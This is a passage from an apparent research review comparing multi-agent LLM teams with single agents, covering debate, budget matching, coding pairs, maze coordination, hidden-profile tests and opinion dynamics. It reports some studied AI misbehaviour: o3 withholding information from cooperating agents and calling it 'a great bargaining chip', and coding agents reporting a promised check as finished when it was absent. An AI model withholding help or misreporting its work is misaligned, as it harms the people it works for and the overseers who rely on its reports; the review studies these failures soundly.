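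Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, blame debate's failures on the incentives in the usual designs. Agents told to win may mislead one another, and agents told to reach consensus may drop useful objections too early. Their own design rewards agents for being informative and truthful, and it beat earlier forms of debate at tasks such as finding errors. This is good evidence that some forms of debate work better than others, but it doesn't show whether the best ones beat a vote that uses the same number of tokens. Debate may still improve, because researchers have explored few of the possible designs. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, concludes that most use nearly the same design, in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and the group then votes. The review attributes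 this to convention, not to systematic comparison.

### One agent and five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela matched the budget for thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, not counting the prompt or the final answer. They used two question sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. An invented example is "What is the capital of the country where the director of this film was born?" They kept only the MuSiQue questions with four links.

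The comparison used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The single agent could use the whole computing budget on one call, while each of the five teams had to split the same budget among its workers.

In the sequential team, a planner breaks the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. In the subtask team, the planner looks for parts that workers can do at the same time. The role team gives the full question to two solvers, a fact-finder and a sceptic. In the debate team, two agents answer and then criticise each other's answers. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and both sets of questions.

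| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
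| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At budgets of 500 tokens and above, the single agent has the highest average, though at 10,000 it leads three of the teams by less than a point. These budgets are ceilings, and the single agent usually stopped well before reaching them. The teams used more computing in practice and still did no better. On MuSiQue with a 10,000-token ceiling, for example, a single Qwen agent used 1,462 thinking tokens and answered 27.1% of questions correctly. The debate team used 4,465 and the ensemble 6,230, and both scored about 24.5%.

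The teams' lead at 100 tokens is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini can exceed its thinking budget and a team makes several calls that can each go over. On FRAMES, the sequential team using Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%, but by Google's count the team used 281 tokens and the agent 84. On the Qwen and DeepSeek models, where the limit held, the debate team was only about two points ahead. Tran and Kiela also note that 100 tokens is too few for any useful reasoning.

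The strongest evidence for using a team comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate beat the standard single agent at every budget. With 1,000 tokens allowed, debate scored 44.4% and the single agent 41.3%. It isn't clear which used more computing. By Google's count, the debate used 661 tokens and the single agent 816, but an estimate from the reasoning text Google shows is 760 for the debate and 390 for the single agent. Asking the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering narrowed the gap at most budgets and closed it at 2,000 tokens.

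The overall result was the same with a more recent model. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a sequential team.

The two approaches often fail on different questions. Out of 1,175 MuSiQue questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124, only the sequential team was right on 72, and both were right on 265. The team mentioned about twice as many people, places and other named things in its reasoning as the single agent. This sometimes led the team to an answer that the single agent never considered, but more often the team strayed from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

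### Damaged reasoning and long contexts

Tran and Kiela's information-theory argument for single agents, described earlier, has an exception for agents that use their context badly. To test this exception, they damaged the text of Qwen's reasoning on MuSiQue questions before the model wrote its answer.

| Damage to the reasoning text | One agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of tokens replaced at random | 20.0% | 22.5% |
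| 70% of words masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The team outperformed the single agent only when the researchers replaced or masked most of the reasoning. When they replaced or masked 30% of it, the single agent still did better. The team may have been less affected because the researchers altered only the workers' private reasoning, not the messages the workers passed on.

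The agents received their questions undamaged, although The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* says that the researchers corrupted the input text. The article also presents long contexts as where teams can do better. That may well be true, but this experiment doesn't show it. The single agent won the test with irrelevant sentences, which was the one most like a long, cluttered document.

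### The PACE audit

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE* collects 516 team set-ups from nine published studies, including the four discussed in this section and Kim and colleagues' experiments with tools. For 318 of the set-ups, the studies report both a single pass and a sampled baseline, usually a vote. The team beat the single pass in 123 of these, but failed to beat the sampled baseline in 53 of those 123.

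Only 15 of those 53 wins were clearly larger than chance would produce, so the stronger baseline removed mostly small, doubtful gains.

Across 474 comparisons with a sampled or resource-matched baseline, teams were 4.2 percentage points behind on average and did no better than the baseline in 74% of them. Teams were 5.1 points behind the sampled baselines, whose computing use often went unmeasured, and 1.2 points behind the resource-matched baselines. All the resource-matched comparisons come from Tran and Kiela and from Kim and colleagues, so the smaller gap may be due to their tasks and models rather than the matching.

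Whether teams beat a single agent can depend on what counts as a team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that Tran and Kiela's sequential team is much like one agent thinking in stages. Without it, the other teams he took from their study average 0.2 points ahead of a single agent. That lead comes entirely from the 100-token budget, where the limits didn't hold for Gemini.

The audit has other weaknesses. Its only author, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, didn't choose the studies by a systematic search, and six of the nine were sceptical audits themselves. Zhang and colleagues' study supplies 180 of the 516 set-ups, and without it the average deficit shrinks to 2.9 points. The audit's predicted range for a new study includes results that favour teams. Although its averages describe the nine studies fairly, they are a poor estimate of how often teams help in general.

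He also ran his own experiment on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds, using an average of 19,571 tokens per question, and got 56.7% right. A vote over 16 separate answers got 58.1% right with 13,982 tokens. The difference of about 1.5 points is too small to show that debate was worse, since the 95% interval runs from 6.5 points worse to 3.5 points better. The result rules out only a large advantage for debate. Using another model call to merge several agents' answers did clearly worse than voting, by 7.2 points.

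Another version of the debate replaced each message with an answer to an unrelated question. Accuracy was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than with real messages, so the content of the discussion made little difference to accuracy. But discussion made mistakes harder to spot for an operator who treats agreement as a sign of reliability. After debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

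These are results for one small model from 2024, and stronger models might discuss more usefully.

### Designing a fair test

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes recording six resources for the team and for its rival:

- thinking tokens
- total tokens, read and written
- money
- time
- the number of independent answers
- calls to outside tools, including programs that check answers

No two designs can match on all six resources, so researchers should say which ones they will match before they see any results. Otherwise they could choose whichever resource makes their method look best. Both designs should also use the same models and tools.

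The table applies his rule for unequal budgets, described earlier, to an invented example. In it, the debate uses 20,000 tokens per question and answers 72% of questions correctly, and the researchers have chosen to match total tokens.

| Rival | Tokens used | Score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1,000 | 65% | Undecided, since the debate used 20 times as much |
| Vote over 5 answers | 5,000 | 70% | Undecided, since the debate used four times as much |
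| Vote over 5 answers | 5,000 | 73% | Debate has no advantage, since a cheaper method did better |
| Vote over 20 answers | 20,000 | 70% | Debate beat this rival at equal cost |

Even the last result would show only that debate beat this particular vote. Another single-agent method might have used the 20,000 tokens better.

The right number of votes is larger than the number of agents, and larger than the number of calls. Suppose a question takes *c* tokens to read and an answer takes *ℓ* tokens to write, so that one separate answer costs *c* + *ℓ*. A debate makes *KT* calls, each of which costs at least that much. In every round after the opening one, each of the *K* agents also reads the latest answers from its *K* − 1 colleagues. The total cost is

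*KT*(*c* + *ℓ*) + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*ℓ*

Dividing this by the cost of one answer gives the number of separate answers that the same tokens would buy:

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

where *r* = *ℓ*/(*c* + *ℓ*) is the share of tokens in a separate answer that the model writes itself.

If the question and the answer are 500 tokens each, *r* is 0.5. Five agents that answer and then revise once (*K* = 5, *T* = 2) make ten calls, which use 10,000 tokens for the questions and answers. Before revising, each agent also reads the other four agents' answers, which adds another 10,000 tokens in total. The fair comparison is therefore with a vote over 20 answers rather than five. With a third round, the vote would need 35 answers, and with ten agents and two rounds it would need 65.

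The number of separate answers changes if the researchers match the money spent instead. Providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes. If reading costs a fifth as much as writing, the same five-agent debate costs as much as about 13 separate answers, because much of its extra work is reading.

Researchers should also report how many designs they tried. In a simulation with 20 team designs, none with a real advantage, failing to account for the search led to a false claim of success 24.6% of the time.

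### What equal budgets leave out

An operator may be willing to pay for more tokens to get an answer sooner, but running a team in parallel may save little time on these questions. With a ceiling of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, a single Qwen agent wrote about 1,300 thinking tokens. The four workers in the role team wrote about 1,200 each, and another call then had to combine their answers. The team was therefore probably no faster, though it was slightly more accurate, at 27.1% against 26.3%. Voting is easier to speed up because all the answers can be written at the same time, whereas agents in a debate have to wait for one another between rounds.

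Teams can also combine models with different strengths. When Zhang and colleagues let agents draw their answers from a randomly chosen model, every debate method they tried improved. But separate answers from different models can also be combined by voting, so a fair test compares a mixed-model debate with a vote among the same mixture of models.

Voting works only when separate answers can match. Two working programs or two good summaries are rarely identical, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't use voting on their programming questions. On one programming test, GPT-4o mini scored 85.6% as a team that assigned roles and checked its work, and 78.1% with one step-by-step answer. On another, the team scored 58.9% and the single answer scored 62.3%. For work like this, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests comparing the team with a method that makes several separate attempts, then uses one extra call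 to read them and write a final version.

All these experiments also give every agent the same question and the same evidence. A team might have an advantage if each agent starts with different information, which the next section covers, or if the task is too large for one context window. A single agent can read a huge archive in portions and keep notes, but it loses information whenever it summarises, much as a team does when its members pass on their findings. The questions in FRAMES, MuSiQue and MMLU-Pro are too short to test whether a single agent or a team loses more.

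## Experiments in which agents must divide work or pool information

In some experiments, each agent has only part of the job or part of the evidence, so the agents have to cooperate. This differs from giving five agents the same maths question, which may not need that many. If a team that has to cooperate fails where one fully informed agent succeeds, the likely cause is poor coordination.

### Two features in one codebase

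*CooperBench* has 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. In one, an agent changes image-saving code so that the images can be edited, while its partner adds a backup function to that code. The researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the features can work together. In 77.3% of tasks, their separate solutions for each feature conflict, so agents that ignore each other will often write conflicting code.

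Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on its own copy of the code, though the two can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the copies and run the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. A small model repairs trivial clashes, such as different indentation, so that these don't count as failures.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. MiniMax-M2's success rate also fell by about half when it worked in pairs. The rates of two small Qwen models fell less, but those models rarely succeeded even alone. Besides not needing to communicate, the single agent could read both assignments and edit one copy of the code, so it had nothing to merge. Neither partner in a pair could open the other's files. The gap therefore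 reflects the partners' isolation as well as their poor coordination.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts, but pairs that could send them succeeded no more often than pairs that couldn't. The researchers attribute this to agents discussing where to edit and neglecting what to build. In one case, two agents agreed on exact line numbers but never discussed the values their code should use. Planning early seems to reduce merge conflicts. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The researchers didn't assign agents to plan early, so some of that difference may come from the agents or tasks.

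To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

- In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. One agent promised a check at lines 100 to 104 and reported it finished, but the merged code didn't contain it.
- In 26%, the messages themselves failed, for instance because nobody answered a direct question.

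Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) gives an example of an agent ignoring its partner's plan. One agent warned that their work would conflict if the other added both a section header and the first agent's entry. The other replied that it would add the complete section, including that entry. Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, had expected fluent English to make coordination easier, but found that it often hid the failures.

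The pairs that succeeded made agreements specific enough to check. Some divided a file by line number, and in others one agent proposed two complete plans and its partner picked one. Rewording the instructions helped only slightly. The researchers recommend training agents to cooperate and having them paste the relevant code into their messages as proof, but they didn't test either approach.

In a further test of larger teams on 46 tasks, success also fell, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to pass. If each feature independently passes 82.8% of the time, two will both pass 68.6% of the time, three will all pass 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates for three and four agents are lower than that, so adding agents probably did some harm of its own. *CoCoBench* (2026), which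 tests agents on simulated physical tasks, found a smaller decline, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Its averages cover newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tasks are too different to show whether newer models cope better with larger teams.

With a newer model, a standard pair of agents still did worse than one agent on the coding tasks. *Relic* (2026) reports that one Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26 of 47 tasks, while a standard pair completed 13. A pair organised by the researchers' own method, with no permanent leader, completed 28. The two-task lead over the single agent could easily be luck, but the improvement from 13 to 28 is good evidence that the loss depends on how the pair is organised as well as on the model.

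### Half-specified roles

Each agent in CooperBench knew which feature it had to build, but Huang and colleagues studied instructions that left the division of labour unclear. They found that agents duplicated one another's work. Performance was worst when the instructions were moderately ambiguous. Agents with clear roles followed them, and agents with very vague instructions divided the work themselves. When agents had partial instructions, their attempts to adapt clashed with their assigned roles.

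If an operator tells one agent to cover a company's finances and another to cover its risks, both might analyse its debts, or each might leave them to the other. Without these labels, the agents might have noticed that they needed to divide the work. Huang and colleagues observed that agents with fixed roles tended to carry on with their own part when they should have asked for clarification. They recommend a mechanism for pausing, asking questions and reassigning work. An operator could also take more time to write the original instructions.

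Agents don't always divide the work when they have no assigned roles. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) describes teams of three agents, one of them a planner. When the researchers deleted the role instructions, every agent gave its own final answer. The planner changed most, because a single sentence had been stopping it from answering. However, the replacement prompt asked every agent for its current answer, which made duplication likely. The experiment shows how much a division of labour can depend on one line of a prompt, but it is a poor test of whether agents would divide the work if left alone.

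### Half a maze each

Two agents can also share one job but see different parts of it. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a six-by-six maze. Each agent's map hid about half the squares, but together the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents could talk however they liked for up to 50 turns, and both had to agree to each move.

The score measures how much of the route they completed. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the agents' last valid position is *b* steps from the goal, they score

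(*a* − *b*)/*a*

With an eight-step route, stopping two steps from the goal scores 0.75. Wandering off to a square ten steps away scores −0.25.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Half of them solved the mazes almost perfectly when working alone with the full map. To check whether combining the maps was the difficulty, the researchers also gave a single agent both half-maps, and about a third of the models did significantly worse than with the full map. But nearly all 32 did worse when working with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both half-maps. The drop was especially large for some small models trained to imitate larger ones, such as GPT-5 nano.

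Part of the gap may come from the rules, since the single agent could review its whole route while the pair had to agree on one move at a time. The researchers think it unlikely that pairs failed because they ran out of turns or context.

Many pairs never established a common way to describe the maze. In an example from the 2026 conference version, Davidson and colleagues show one Grok-3 agent giving coordinates as row then column and another giving them as column then row. Neither agent noticed, because the start (1,1) and goal (5,5) are the same in both systems. The first agent could see that the square to the right was open, but accepted its partner's report of a wall there. They agreed to move down instead, where the wall actually was.

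The stronger model in a mixed pair usually couldn't bring the pair up to its own standard, even though it should have been able to veto bad moves. When o3 was paired with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 typically opened by setting out a coordinate system, fixing the starting position and asking for the missing squares, but when it went second it tended to copy its partner's looser style.

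This suggested a remedy that Davidson and colleagues call relay inference, in which a strong model writes only the opening and a weak one then takes over. Even one message from o3 substantially raised the scores of pairs of GPT-4.1 mini agents and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents. The message couldn't have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half the maze. The later o3 joined the weak agents' conversation, the less it helped. An operator might get much the same benefit by specifying the coordinate system in the instructions, but the researchers were interested in agents from different organisations, which have no shared instructions.

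### Sending a probability instead of a choice

Agents may understand each other's words but not say how sure they are. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) use a simple model of two agents, Alice and Bob, to show why this matters.

Suppose Alice and Bob have to choose between routes A and B. Alice's first fact gives A a 70% chance of being right. Bob's fact will either raise this to 85% or lower it to 55%. Alice has a second fact, but she can interpret it only if she knows whether Bob's fact raises or lowers the chance. If Bob's fact lowers it to 55%, her second fact may lower it further, to 45%, making B the better choice.

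If they exchange only their preferred routes, Alice says A, and Bob agrees because A is still more likely. Alice can't tell whether he is 85% or 55% sure, so she can't use her second fact, and they choose A. If Bob instead sends "55%", she can work out his fact and switch to B. In the researchers' version of this game, agents that exchange only choices end up with the worse option a quarter of the time.

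This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Language models are often overconfident, and may shift their estimates towards whatever the last speaker said. When Shi and colleagues tried the method with language-model agents on the maze task, asking the agents for probabilities often did no better than asking them for a move. A correction learned from earlier estimates and their outcomes improved decisions for every model they tested. To learn that correction, an operator would need similar tasks with known answers.

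### Help that costs nothing

The agents in the maze try to share information but do it badly. Huang and colleagues also studied agents that hide or distort information to increase their own earnings. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that motive and told the agents to cooperate.

Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. The game has 100 pieces of information, spread among the agents, and each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like for free, and a sender keeps its own copy. Only the agent that submits a task earns the $10,000 for it, so sending a piece neither helps nor harms the sender. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

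The best strategy is to ask for everything missing, answer every request and submit tasks as soon as they are ready. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks. To separate inability from unwillingness, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the requests, and agents only had to answer them and submit tasks. In the other, software answered all the requests, and agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the simple program's total.

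| Model | Normal game | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

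Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but was bad at making them. The three models that failed when they had to answer requests (o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini) did very well when software answered for them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three understood the game but withheld information.

o3's private notes are further evidence of this. In 39.3% of them, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way. The researchers counted such notes by searching for key phrases, and they acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not have determined its actions.

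The evidence that o3-mini refused to help other agents is much weaker. It completed fewer tasks when software made the requests than in the normal game, even though that should have made its job easier. But only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage, and in the normal game it answered 94.6% of requests. When software made the requests, it also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks it had all the pieces for, down from 95.4%, and failing to submit a finished task isn't a refusal to help anyone. The software asked every holder for every missing piece, so o3-mini may have been overwhelmed by the number of requests.

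Yadav and colleagues separately tried three remedies in the normal game: spelling out the best strategy in the instructions, paying senders $1,000 for each piece they shared, and hiding the other agents' earnings. The payment nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, but this was still only half the simple program's total. Spelling out the strategy raised GPT-5 mini's output from 79 tasks to 157 and DeepSeek-R1's from 94 to 166. Hiding earnings more than doubled GPT-4.1 mini's very low total but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average by 15%.

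The researchers treat instructions as the remedy for models that lack competence and payments as the remedy for models that lack willingness. Only o3 fits this pattern neatly. GPT-5 mini and o3-mini, which they class as unwilling, both gained more from instructions than from payments. The instructions told agents to answer requests, so they may have improved willingness too. Instructions cost nothing and helped all eight models at least a little, so they are the obvious remedy to try first.

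The researchers report that efficiency collapsed with 20 agents, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 73.2%. But the two percentages appear to measure different things. The first is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, while the second matches the number of completed tasks divided by 400, roughly the most that 20 agents could complete. As a share of the simple program's total, Gemini 2.5 Pro's output fell only from 79% to 73%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 65% to 51%, and o3's rose from 17% to 18%. Most models did somewhat worse in larger groups, but total output grew for every model except DeepSeek-R1.

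The paper's title should also be read with some caution. Across the eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with performance (0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a positive or negative relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both one of the most capable models and the best cooperator. All eight date from 2025, so the results don't show whether newer models behave the same way.

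### Evidence split among five agents

In Yadav and colleagues' game, each agent had a directory listing what to ask for and whom to ask. But in other settings, an agent often doesn't know that a colleague has anything useful. Psychologists study this situation with hidden-profile tests, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Each member of a group gets some shared facts and some private ones. The shared facts point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining all the facts.

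Suppose four shared facts favour one job candidate and six private facts favour another. A member who knows the four shared facts and only two of the private ones will prefer the first candidate by four to two, although the full set of ten favours the second by six to four.

*Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups were much less likely to find the right answer when the facts were split among their members. It also describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 such problems for language models, on which groups of agents fail in many of the same ways.

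A low score on a hidden profile could also mean that the problem is too hard even for an agent with all the facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) proposes two checks. An agent with all the facts should be right at least 80% of the time, and agents with only some of the facts should be right no more than 20% of the time before they talk to each other.

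Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-profile experiment on Llama 3.1 8B appears to satisfy both conditions. Each question had four possible answers. All five agents saw the same four criteria favouring a decoy, and each also saw two of the six criteria favouring the right answer. The table gives the results for 200 questions.

| Method | Correct | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
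| Guessing | 25.0% | none |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote over 5 separate answers from partial evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 such answers | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Debate beat the 30-answer vote by 17 points on a nearly equal budget, but the debating agents still did worse than guessing. Looking only at the equal-budget comparison would therefore have made teamwork seem successful. The vote was easy to beat because most agents with partial evidence chose the decoy, so adding votes only made the decoy more likely to win.

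Accuracy was higher when agents' messages were replaced with irrelevant ones from other questions, as in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiment. It should have fallen if agents had been learning from one another's facts. When an agent and its four colleagues all favoured the decoy, the agent abandoned it only 4.4% of the time in a real debate, compared with 63.0% after irrelevant messages. The irrelevant messages apparently helped by disrupting agreement on the decoy. The comparison is rough, since the version with irrelevant messages used 48% more tokens and the same four candidate names appeared in every question.

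The agents rarely shared enough information with one another. All five mentioned all their private criteria on only 6% of questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B, which reasons at greater length, did no better in a smaller test. It answered all 50 questions correctly with the full evidence and none when the evidence was split among agents. Private thinking made up 94% of its text, and messages the rest. Neither model is recent, so stronger models may share more.

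Giving one agent all the evidence was the remedy that clearly worked for these questions, and it used about a thirtieth of the tokens. When access rules prevent that, a way of checking answers might help a team. In a small follow-up with 80 Python problems and verified answers, scores were 8.7 points higher with real messages than with irrelevant ones, although the 95% interval runs from 1.3 points lower to 18.8 points higher.

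## Experiments on group discussion: polarisation, conformity and lost facts

Many questions put to groups, such as how much risk a company should take, have no known correct answer, so researchers can't score a group's accuracy on them. They can still measure how discussion changes members' opinions, and psychologists have done this with people since the 1960s. In early experiments, small groups chose among options that differed in risk, and members often favoured riskier options after discussion than before. Psychologists called this the risky shift.

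The risky shift turned out to be one case of group polarisation. Discussion can also make groups more cautious, more hostile to outsiders or more lenient in punishing, as Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017) note in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes an event in Colorado where liberals moved further left and conservatives further right after discussing three issues. It adds that even like-minded groups can become less extreme with the right structure.

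Psychologists measure the shift relative to a neutral point. Suppose three people rate a plan from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral. If they start at 6, 6 and 7 and all choose 8 after talking, the group has polarised because its average has moved further from neutral, from 6.3 to 8. If they had all chosen 6, they would have converged without polarising.

Most psychologists accept two explanations of group polarisation, according to Gabbay and colleagues, who cite a 1986 review by Daniel Isenberg among others. The first is that members hear new arguments for a view they already hold. If one member likes a plan because it is cheap and another because it is quick, each gains an extra reason to support it. The second is social comparison, in which members move towards the position their culture admires, such as a bold one. Neither explanation applies easily to AI agents. Copies of one model with the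 same instructions probably produce much the same arguments, and it isn't obvious that social comparison affects them.

Gabbay and colleagues tested a third explanation on groups of three people who discussed bets on American football. Both standard explanations predict that discussion will raise bets whichever team a group backs, but bets rose significantly only when groups backed the favourite, as the researchers' theory had predicted. According to that theory, the members with the most extreme views can find it easier to form a majority. Suppose three people would bet $2, $7 and $12 on the favourite. By the researchers' formula, they believe the bet has about a 63%, 80% and 87% chance of winning. If they discuss chances instead of dollars, the two larger bettors are closer to each other than to the third. Those two may settle on $9.50, which is midway between their bets and above the group's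 average of $7.

### Simulated panels that stayed in the middle

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with agents playing people, described in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. Four agents start with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 (an average of +1.5) on a scale from −3 to +3. They discuss a question until they agree, then each gives a new rating.

The researchers repeated this in 24 configurations, combining three models with different prompt wordings. The average rating moved by −0.09 points, slightly towards neutral. The 90% interval, based on the variation between configurations, runs from about −0.28 to +0.10, which rules out a large polarising shift in this set-up but not a very small one. In 21 of the 24 runs, the group's final average was between 1 and 2, which looks like compromise.

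Liu and colleagues then added one of five sentences to every agent's profile. They expected four of the sentences to increase polarisation and one to reduce it.

| Gist of the added sentence | Expected effect on the shift | Measured effect | Speaking turns per discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.5 |
| New arguments are easier to agree with | increase | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| You prefer saying what you think to meeting in the middle | increase | +0.09 | 6.2 |
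| This is a question of fact | increase | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| You care about the question | increase | −0.08 | 3.8 |
| You don't want to hold up the group | decrease | −0.23 | 2.3 |

Only the sentence about not holding up the group had an effect clearly different from zero. The sentence about new arguments came close, and the published figures imply a 90% interval for its effect from about −0.02 to +0.40. A larger experiment might well find that this sentence polarises agents, as the theory about people predicts.

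The discussions were also very short, averaging 2.5 speaking turns among four agents. At least one agent usually said nothing, so the agents had little chance to hear new arguments. Telling agents to say what they think more than doubled the number of turns, but most ratings were still near the middle.

A more serious limitation is that every group leaned the same way. Models can have their own bias, which might hide a polarising effect or be mistaken for one. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), agents tended to end up agreeing with the statement they were discussing. Agents on a Mistral model readily accepted opinions that favoured the statement but resisted opposing ones, whatever their own position. With this bias, a group that began slightly in favour would appear to polarise, while one that began slightly against would appear to depolarise.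 Starting half the groups in favour and half against would separate the bias from group polarisation.

### Ending outside the starting range

If agents only averaged one another's opinions, three that started at 6, 6 and 7 could never reach 8. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the best-known averaging model to show how a group might pool its opinions into a consensus, as Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*. Each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the group's. An average can't fall outside the range of the numbers averaged, so no opinion ever leaves the starting range. A later version also pulls each agent back towards its own first opinion, but the limit still holds because that opinion is within the starting range.

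In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) report that agents broke this limit. Three copies of a model diagnosed a patient from their symptoms, choosing from 42 diseases and giving a probability for each of their top five. Each agent then answered again in five more rounds, each time after seeing its own last answer and one neighbour's. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the right disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, which was higher than any agent's starting value.

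The proposed cause is a hidden anchor, a belief built into the model that the agent's first answer doesn't fully express. If an agent currently gives the disease probability *x*, its neighbour gives *y* and its anchor is *b*, its next answer is

*x* − *α*(*x* − *y*) − *β*(*x* − *b*)

where *α* is the strength of the neighbour's pull and *β* the strength of the anchor's. Suppose all the agents start at 0.60 with an anchor of 0.95, and *β* is 0.34. The neighbours exert no pull because they all agree, but the anchor moves everyone to 0.72 after one round, 0.80 after two and 0.91 after five. Nobody has heard a higher number from anyone else.

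Pokharel and Dantu ran each of three models 30 times, on ten cases.

| Model | Runs that exceeded the starting range by more than 0.10 | Estimated strength of the anchor | Runs in which the group ended on the right disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 0.34 | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.36 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.34 | 57% |

The anchors were about equally strong in all three models, but only Llama's were usually far outside the starting range. The anchor model predicted new runs clearly better than averaging did only for Llama. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result therefore rests on one model. Llama was also the least accurate of the three, so moving beyond the starting range was not a sign of better reasoning.

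The results depend heavily on the 0.10 margin. With a margin of 0.02, all three models exceed the range in about 75% of runs, but chance could produce that. Each run has three starting answers and 15 later ones, so if all 18 varied randomly around the same level, the highest would be among the later answers 83% of the time. Llama's average excess of 0.22 is harder to explain by chance, though its answers also fluctuated the most. Because the agents saw a neighbour's answer in every run, the experiment can't show whether they would have moved just as far by reconsidering alone.

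If a group's final answer really falls outside the range of its members' first opinions, it shows that an operator can't assume groups will settle within that range. It still isn't group polarisation, because a choice among 42 diseases has no neutral point for the group to move away from.

### How camps form

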